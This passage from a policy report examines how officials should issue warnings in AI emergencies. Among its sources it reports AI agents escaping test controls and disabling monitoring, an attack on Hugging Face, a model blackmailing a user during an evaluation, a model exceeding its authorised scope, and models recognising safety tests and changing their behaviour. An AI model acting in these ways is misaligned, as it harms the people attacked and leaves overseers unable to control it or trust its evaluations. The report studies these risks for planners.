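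The loss of credibility is still a reason to prefer one agreed range to two rival numbers, provided the experts really agree on it. If one expert says 1 percent and another says 20, an official can announce "between 1 and 20 percent" only if both accept that as a fair summary. If each is sure the other is wrong, the official is claiming a consensus that doesn't exist, and journalists will find this out when they call either expert.

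### How far AI experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) first cites two well-known researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16 percent from people in industry and 9 percent from AI safety researchers. The group columns in the table give the average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

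| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
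| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The 77 percent figure and the share in the next row add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably think the risks deserve attention but that other people exaggerate them. An official who quoted only the 77 percent in a warning would make the field look more united than it is.

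Opinions also vary widely within the sample. On most of these statements the standard deviation is about 1.2 points on a scale that spans four points, and safety researchers and people in industry differ by an average of two points on whether the risks are overstated. These group averages are rough because only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not respond, and those who did may have had stronger views.

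Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Sixty-three percent of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. He concludes that researchers need to explain such concepts better. Better explanations may help, but people who find the arguments weak have little reason to learn the terms. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about conventional machine learning than the other respondents did.

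The sceptics' reasons have different consequences for a warning. Many doubt that AGI is near, and only 27 percent of the sample agreed that existing methods could produce it. That doubt is a reason to give AGI less priority in long-term planning, but it has little bearing on intrusions by existing systems, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Those who regard AI systems as tools without goals of their own could still support a warning about people who misuse them. Someone who believes that operators can always turn off a misbehaving system should not object in principle to warning operators to do so.

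The largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered a shorter period. In late 2025, 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks, ranging from false information to cyberattacks. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

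The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or hacking, was 21.5 percent. The panel still put every risk above 5 percent, and five above 10 percent, when it assumed that organisations and governments would take pragmatic precautions.

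These figures are averages. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5 percent runs from 16.9 to 26.4, but it describes uncertainty about the average, so many individual experts could have answered well outside it. Field cites an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts in which opinions did vary. Roughly 40 percent of the researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent, so most of the others put it at 10 percent or lower.

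A sceptic could also question whether the Delphi panel's estimates are plausible when combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the combined figure should be lower, but many people would find even half of that hard to believe. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

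Both groups of experts answered before the incidents of summer 2026, and some may have changed their minds since. The questions were also about AI in general, which matters more to a planner. An expert's opinion about catastrophe by 2030 is a poor guide to what she would advise a hospital to do tonight, so officials will have to ask her for that advice.

### When different probabilities lead to the same action

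A simple rule shows when a disagreement about probability matters. Call the probability of the harm *p*, the cost of a precaution *C*, and the loss that the precaution would avoid *L*. The precaution is worth taking if the expected loss is greater than the cost:

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose an attack would cost a group of hospitals $1 billion, and cutting one connection for the night would cost $5 million. The threshold for cutting it is a 0.5 percent chance of an attack (5 ÷ 1,000). An expert who puts the chance at 1 percent expects a loss of $10 million, and one who puts it at 20 percent expects a loss of $200 million. Both should want the connection cut, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 20.

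If the only precaution is to shut down every computer for several days at a cost of $100 million, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and the two experts disagree about whether to act. The table adds two more cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Cost of precaution | Share of the $1 billion loss it prevents | Threshold | Expert who says 1% | Expert who says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | All | 0.5% | Act | Act |
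| $5 million | 40% | 1.25% | Don't act | Act |
| $100 million | All | 10% | Don't act | Act |
| $250 million | All | 25% | Don't act | Don't act |

In the second row, the experts no longer agree, although neither has changed her mind about the attack. The 0.5 percent threshold applies only if cutting the connection would prevent the whole loss. If the intruder is already inside the hospitals, cutting it may prevent much less. Officials therefore need to ask experts both how likely the harm is and whether the precaution would work.

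Officials would do better to recognise that the experts disagree about what to do, and to choose which risk to run, than to average the experts' estimates. In the third row, the ordinary average of 1 and 20 percent is 10.5 percent, just above the threshold, so the hospitals should shut down. The geometric mean, which Cabantous and colleagues used to choose the single probability in their experiment, is about 4.5 percent, so the hospitals should not shut down. A $100 million decision would then depend on the type of average, with no new evidence about the attack.

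The rule ignores who pays and who saves, treating a dollar spent by a hospital as equal to a dollar saved by a patient or an insurer. It also requires someone to measure deaths and money in the same unit. The cost of a precaution should also include any harm it does to patients and any loss of trust if nothing happens.

The rule favours evacuating the area around La Soufrière even on fairly modest assumptions. At Tomblin's one-in-eight chance of a large eruption, evacuation would have saved 9,200 lives on average, at about $37,000 each, if such an eruption would have killed everyone in the area. If it would have killed one person in ten, the cost per life saved is about $370,000. But the $342 million was the cost of an evacuation that lasted until December, and nobody could have known in August that it would last that long. Officials who keep a precaution in place should therefore repeat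 the calculation as the cost rises and the evidence changes. The same applies to a hospital that has been working on paper for a week.

Planners can use the rule to work out the threshold for each likely precaution before an emergency, then during the emergency ask experts only whether the probability is above it. Experts who disagree about whether the probability is 1 percent or 20 percent may easily agree that it is more than 0.5 percent. If they split over a disruptive precaution, a less disruptive one may have enough support, such as blocking the supplier's access while leaving the hospital's own network running.

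Disagreement about how the harm would happen needs a different check, which is whether the competing theories call for the same action. If hospitals should disconnect whether an AI agent or a criminal gang is behind an intrusion, that disagreement doesn't affect the advice. But the advice does depend on whether the attack would come through a flaw that the supplier's latest update repairs or through the update itself, because hospitals should install the update at once in the first case and must not install it in the second.

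### Being certain about the right thing

The advice to be certain still applies to the instruction, the deadline and the established facts, but not to a disputed forecast. All officials should give the same instruction even if their advisers give different odds. The advice to tell people that experts agree on the action applies only after officials have asked the experts about that action. If the experts agree, a warning could say: "Experts who have examined the intrusion disagree about how likely an attack is. All of them advise hospitals to disconnect from the supplier by 9 p.m." This wording is honest about the disagreement and lets people act without deciding which forecast is right.

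If the experts disagree about the action too, officials should drop the claim of agreement and take responsibility for the decision. The préfet could have said that scientists disagreed about the volcano, that one of them had put the chance of a large eruption at one in eight, and that this was too high a risk for more than 70,000 people. He would have had less to retract in November. In an AI emergency, officials might say, "Our advisers disagree about whether hospitals should shut down. The health ministry has decided that they should, because an attack could stop life-support equipment. We will review this at noon tomorrow." Some hospitals will probably hesitate more than if the experts agreed, though no experiment has measured how many. Hiding the disagreement would only delay that hesitation until a dissenting adviser spoke to the press.

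Officials should report how many advisers hold each view. If nine of ten favour disconnecting, the warning should give that figure and not imply an even split. Officials should also have a second team immediately check the evidence on which the decision most depends, because at La Soufrière more than a month passed between the report of fresh glass and the Los Alamos finding. They should say who the advisers are and which of them work for AI companies, because people will want to know that before deciding whom to believe.

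## Warnings from companies that profit from the technology

Forecasters at a weather service earn the same salary whether a hurricane hits the coast or turns out to sea, so people who doubt a hurricane warning usually doubt its accuracy rather than the forecasters' motives. In an AI emergency, the frontier developer whose system is causing the danger may be the first to detect it, because the developer holds the logs. That company could lose customers by announcing the danger, but in some circumstances it could gain from doing so. Planners have to decide how far to rely on the company's statements and what arrangements would make those statements more reliable.

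### Reasons to say too little

A company that admits its system is dangerous may lose sales and attract lawsuits. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his office's claim that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those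 incidents.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that Bonta has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. His complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its discovery that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer.

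A company can also understate a danger through its choice of words. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read, as less certain. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed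 the company's early warning threshold.

### Reasons to say too much

Other critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger, because a system that could take over the internet sounds worth paying for. Much of this criticism concerns *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. Amodei argued that companies must slow down the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

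Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and citing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. President Trump went further, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler in response, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. An established company might welcome a rule that costs it millions if the same rule keeps newcomers out. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading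 of the essay, but takes Amodei's worries at face value.

Exaggeration can also shift blame. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and presented it as evidence of what highly capable agents can now do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI for using an environment with exploitable flaws to test models it knew were dangerous. A company that describes an incident as a danger to the world draws attention away from its own mistakes, even if the description is accurate.

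Critics have made similar complaints about safety research. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, and one model threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that most news coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said such tests were in effect designed to grab headlines. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, replied that people needed to see what the risks looked like. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models, had also found that many tests of this kind lacked control conditions and that people often exaggerated what the results showed.

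These arguments are reasons to doubt a company's word, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary, because a company can have a motive to warn about a real danger.

### Speaking against one's own interest

Defenders of the companies reply that some warnings go against the company's interests, and psychologists have tested whether people find such speakers more persuasive. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had people read arguments about the powers of courts and prosecutors, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker powers, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

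Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, traced the effect to what listeners expect. Students read a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. If they believed that he had a business background, or that he was addressing the company's supporters, they found him less biased and changed their opinions more. He was less persuasive as an environmentalist speaking to environmentalists. Listeners may suspect that a speaker's background has given him a one-sided view of the facts, which the researchers called "knowledge bias", or that he knows the facts but is unwilling to tell them to this audience, which they called "reporting bias".

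Warnings from AI companies may contain both sincere error and deliberate distortion. An engineer who works with a powerful model every day may sincerely overrate it, and a chief executive with shares to sell may slant what he says. Outside auditors can do more about deliberate distortion than about sincere error, especially if they trained in the same small field as the engineers and share their assumptions.

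These experiments measured opinions about public policy rather than protective action. The researchers also controlled what participants knew about the speaker's interests, whereas outside the laboratory people disagree about what an AI company's interests are. Someone who thinks the company just wants to sell software takes a call to slow down as an admission, but someone who has read about the share sale may take it as advertising.

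### How people respond to sources they don't trust

In February 2023, a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. *What drives household protective actions in an industrial crisis?* reports a survey of 259 people in Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia about how they responded to possible contamination of their homes. They had no official warnings or recommended actions to follow. Environmental cues played a limited role in their decisions. Social cues such as community engagement mattered significantly, and so did whether people perceived the response as fair and transparent. The researchers add that gaps in sampling and testing may have kept hazards from being detected, which would have weakened any warning.

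This survey is small and doesn't isolate the effect of a company's financial stake. Environmental cues may have played a limited role only because indoor contamination produces few of them. But like people near a quiet AI intrusion, the residents could not check the danger by looking. If perceived fairness matters in the same way in AI incidents, officials will need to show both their conclusions and how they reached them.

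The public would have very little trust in AI companies at the start of an emergency. In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent said "not so much", 21 percent had some trust and 3 percent had a lot. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended ten days earlier found that 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

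People can distrust the leaders of AI companies and still agree with them, so the low trust that Quinnipiac found does not show that the public would ignore a company's warning. In the same poll, 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Together, these 77 percent wanted at least roughly what Amodei had asked for. Since 74 percent had little or no trust in AI leaders, at least 51 percent must have wanted this while distrusting people in his position (77 + 74 − 100).

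Distrust of this kind probably weakens a company's reassurances more than its warnings. People who expect companies to hide dangers will more readily believe a company that announces a danger than one that says the danger has passed. No one has tested this with AI, but it follows from the experiments on people who speak against their own interest. It is a good reason not to let a developer announce the end of an emergency.

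### How much a company's warning should count

A hypothetical example shows how a source's bias affects the value of its warning. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system poses a serious danger. The company that built it would warn in 60 percent of dangerous cases, but also in 40 percent of safe ones, because warnings bring it publicity. An independent body would warn in 60 percent of dangerous cases and 10 percent of safe ones.

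In 1,000 such situations, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The company warns in 60 of the dangerous cases and 360 of the safe ones, so only 60 of its 420 warnings, or 14 percent, are about real dangers. The independent body warns in 60 dangerous cases and 90 safe ones, so 60 of its 150 warnings, or 40 percent, are about real dangers. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(danger | warning) = *p* × *a* / [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

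Here *p* is the probability of danger before the warning, *a* is how often the source warns when there is danger, and *b* is how often it warns when there is none. The table also includes a company that tends to keep quiet to protect its sales.

| Source | Warns when dangerous | Warns when safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from warning | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
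| Independent body | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Company that loses from warning | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |

How officials should interpret a company's warnings or silence depends on its bias. If the company usually hides problems, they should take its rare warnings very seriously and learn almost nothing from its silence. If it tends to sound alarming, a warning should still raise their estimate of the danger, but only slightly. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the company warned more often in safe cases than in dangerous ones. Showing that would take much more than pointing out that the company has something to sell.

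The same arithmetic shows when a costly warning is more credible. Suppose issuing a warning becomes expensive, and the first company responds by warning half as often in every case. It now warns in 30 percent of dangerous cases and 20 percent of safe ones, and the chance of danger after a warning is still 14 percent. If the expense instead deters mainly unfounded warnings, so that the company warns in 10 percent of safe cases and still in 60 percent of dangerous ones, its warnings are as informative as the independent body's. The expense therefore makes a warning more credible only if warning is more expensive, or less worthwhile, when the danger isn't real.

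Under the formula, the estimate rises from 14 to 50 percent if an independent body examines the evidence itself and also warns. The estimate should stay at 14 percent if that body only repeats what the company told it.

Officials don't always have to determine a company's motive for issuing a warning before they act. In the earlier hospital example, cutting one connection made sense above a 0.5 percent chance of an attack, while the most expensive shutdown made sense only above 25 percent. At a 14 percent chance, hospitals should cut the connection but keep their systems running, and at 40 percent they should shut down.

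### The essay and the shelved model

The slowdown Amodei wanted would, by design, cost Anthropic little relative to its rivals. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He did commit the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whether or not anyone else followed. In November, Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't.

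Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This means the company was moving unusually fast when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, but the estimate can't show that he ignored his own advice, because most of that year came before his essay.

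The same investigation supports one of his two reasons, because METR believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this surprised many people, including METR's own team, although OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying it for some time. Anyone who had dismissed the claim as marketing would have been wrong. But METR measured the speed of development, so its finding doesn't test Amodei's forecast about a botnet.

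In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This decision is more convincing evidence of a real problem than a warning about what future systems might do, because OpenAI gave up sales, at least for a time, and did so for an unflattering reason. Customers may be attracted by a model that sounds frighteningly powerful, but they are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision may still have been in OpenAI's interest, because the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and another incident like the Hugging Face attack could have harmed it more than a delay. Outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered most.

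Neither the essay nor the decision told households or hospitals to do anything. Their main use to planners is as practice in judging a company's motives.

### Remedies and their status in December 2026

Outsiders can rarely tell what a company gives up by issuing a warning, so governments would do better to change who sees the evidence and who must report it. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding the need for this. He wrote that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

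| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | A check on whether safety controls work | Unclear who decides what counts as a pass | Voluntary, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who can read evidence inside the company | The company chooses them and can redact their reports | METR at Anthropic; a pilot with four organisations at OpenAI |
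| Duty to report incidents | Less freedom to stay silent | Narrow definitions of an incident | In force in California and the European Union; in New York from 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can correct a false account | An employee may see only part of the evidence | In force in California for some employees |

Embedded evaluators have made the most visible progress. In October, six METR employees received computers, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* lists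 four conditions that Anthropic sets for evaluators: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks there, does not meet the last condition because it needs the company's approval before it publishes.

METR studied Anthropic's acceleration under an earlier arrangement, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is a serious limitation, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that it made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase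 the risk. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it in confidence to a government deciding whether to issue a warning.

OpenAI's programme is more restricted. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people there for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it may explain publicly what limits it works under. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships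 over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of OpenAI's choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because regulators send supervisors into banks, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it uses the companies' computing credits and can't do this work unless they give it access.

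Audits face a similar problem. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its programme supports the commitment to independent assessment it made under the White House Accord. Amodei wants the law to require independent testing and auditing. Mowshowitz supports this but doubts it would have much effect, since companies might write reports that satisfy the auditor and reveal little. Audits also follow a schedule, so one could show a planner beforehand whether a company's monitoring is likely to notice an intrusion, but it would be of little help during one.

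Reporting duties are more useful in an emergency. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties make a company's silence more informative, because it may now be illegal. But most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack physically harmed nobody, and lawyers could argue over whether it fell under the law's remaining category, which concerns models that deceive their developers to get around controls. To give planners early notice, a law would need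 to cover intrusions and loss of control before anyone is hurt, and set a deadline in hours. It could also reward prompt reporting, for example with lower penalties, so that companies are less tempted to wait.

Whistleblowers can reveal a danger that a company has hidden or say that its public alarm is exaggerated. Because they risk their careers, listeners may find them persuasive, just as they believed the criminal who argued against his own interest for stronger courts. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing serious risks who report a danger to the authorities, but an engineer in another department may not have that protection. Staff could raise concerns more quietly with evaluators, provided the evaluators can speak to them alone. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. At OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation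 with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

### Who should issue the warning

The advice to use a credible source still applies, but a frontier developer can't be that source on its own. A public body should issue the warning and treat the company's report as a reason to investigate. While its reviewers read the logs, it can recommend precautions that are cheap enough to justify on the company's word alone. Expensive precautions should wait for the reviewers' first findings, unless the delay would be more dangerous than a mistake. Officials should not take a company's silence as a sign of safety.

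Planners should prioritize a legal duty to report within hours and a right for the government to see the evidence itself. Embedded evaluators could make the first review much faster because they already know the company's systems. Their agreements should let them telephone the responsible agency immediately, without going through the procedure for publishing a report, and planners should check now whether the agreements allow this.

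A government has interests too. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so some Americans would doubt its reassurances, and others would wonder why it had changed its mind if it issued a warning. This is another reason to name the reviewers and state any connection they have with the company. A warning could read: "The developer reported this intrusion at noon. Specialists from the national cybersecurity agency, who have no financial ties to the company, have examined its records and confirmed that the intrusion is continuing."

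## A hazard that may react to being watched and warned about

An AI hazard might react to being watched and warned about, unlike a hurricane, which does not change course because forecasters track it or tell people to leave. Even careful reviewers with no financial ties to a frontier developer could reach the wrong conclusion about its system if the system behaved differently while they examined it.

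Unlike storms and floods, AI hazards may react to being watched and warned about, as human attackers do, and planners have to consider three possible reactions. An AI system could behave well in tests, so that officials see no reason to warn anyone. The system, or a person misusing it, could also change tactics after a public warning or interfere with the warning messages. There is far more evidence that AI systems behave differently in tests than that they react to public warnings or tamper with them.

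### Chance and strategic hazards

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, distinguish between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to an opponent with an interest in causing harm. They show mathematically that a defender with limited resources should concentrate them on the sites where they do the most good when the threat is chance, but spread them to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an opponent.

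Suppose a security team has ten days to divide between two hospitals. A shutdown would cost $90 million at the large hospital and $80 million at the small one. Each day of work reduces that loss by $4 million at the large hospital and $2 million at the small one. If a random fault is equally likely to hit either, the team should spend all ten days at the large hospital. A shutdown would then cost $50 million there and $80 million at the small one, an average of $65 million. But an attacker who knew the plan would choose the small hospital and cause the $80 million loss. Spending five days at each would make the loss $70 million at either hospital, which is worse than the $65 million average for a random fault but better than the $80 million loss from an attacker.

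*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) objects to using methods designed for engineered systems to estimate the risk of terrorism. Terrorists look for information and compare ways of attacking before they decide. An estimate of where they will strike can therefore become wrong once they learn how defenders have used it.

Some AI hazards, such as a fault in a widely used AI service, depend mostly on chance. Others are strategic, such as a criminal using AI to break into hospitals. An AI agent acting outside its operators' control is harder to classify. If hospitals block one way in and the agent tries another, officials have to treat it much as they would a human attacker, whether or not it has any lasting aim.

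A hazard that can react to warnings complicates the advice to tell people outside the danger area that they are safe. Telling people they are safe from a flood does not change where the water goes, but an intruder who reads that only large hospitals are disconnecting might turn to clinics. Officials could instead say that they have found no sign of an attack on clinics so far, and tell clinics what to do if that changes.

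### Why a correct warning can look like a false alarm

A hospital that disconnects its computers after a warning and is never attacked may not know whether the warning was false. The same doubt arises whenever a warning leads attackers to call off their plan. If officials issued ten warnings about real plans and the attackers abandoned seven of them, the record would show a false alarm rate of 70 percent, although the officials had made no mistakes. The recorded rate for American tornado warnings is similar, but it doesn't have this problem because a warning cannot stop a tornado.

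Israel faced this difficulty in 1973. It partly mobilised its army in the spring, when Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack, and no attack came. The mobilisation might have deterred Egypt, or Egypt might not have intended to attack then. When worrying signs appeared again in the autumn, Israeli leaders did not order a full mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses that war and Pearl Harbor to argue that leaders who count on an unambiguous warning can bring on disaster by waiting for certainty.

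The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that major failures to warn of attacks come mainly from leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, not from analysts who miss the evidence. He also thought the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, were either impractical or created new problems. For example, officials who always assume the worst about an AI system would issue many more mistaken warnings. An opponent can deliberately cause more of these mistakes. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo lists deception and a "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of the analyst's work.

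A warning may scare attackers away, so officials should not count it as false just because no attack followed. But an official could use the same reasoning to excuse every mistaken warning. Outside reviewers should therefore check whether the evidence of a planned attack was sound, and officials should admit that some cases will never be settled.

Terrorism alerts illustrate the further problem of warning the public without telling attackers what the authorities know. From 2002 to 2011, the US government published a five-colour threat level that never fell below yellow, the middle colour. A change of colour usually came without a place, a date or an action to take. In terms of the PADM, someone who heard that the level had risen to orange might accept that a threat existed but could not work out whether it concerned them or what to do. The government replaced the colours with alerts that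 describe the threat and have an end date. The end date helps the public, but an attacker can wait for it to pass.

### How well AI models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They used 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every record, such as whether the record looked like part of a real workflow.

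The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random test record and one random real record, a model rates the test record as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's newest models each scored higher than the same company's older models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are in a test.

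Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being tested, unprompted, in its written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly examined an experimental training run that was part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. In tests of whether the model behaved as its developers intended, the share of answers that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. In tests of capability, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI said in March 2026 that this part of the training was meant only to make the model more capable and came before any safety training.

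Such reasoning was very rare in ordinary use. Reviewers at OpenAI looked for a broader category, any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model, and confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT responses. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so such counts can be too low.

A third kind of measurement looks at whether recognizing a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little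 or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. OpenAI's newest models show the same trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### What recognition does to behaviour

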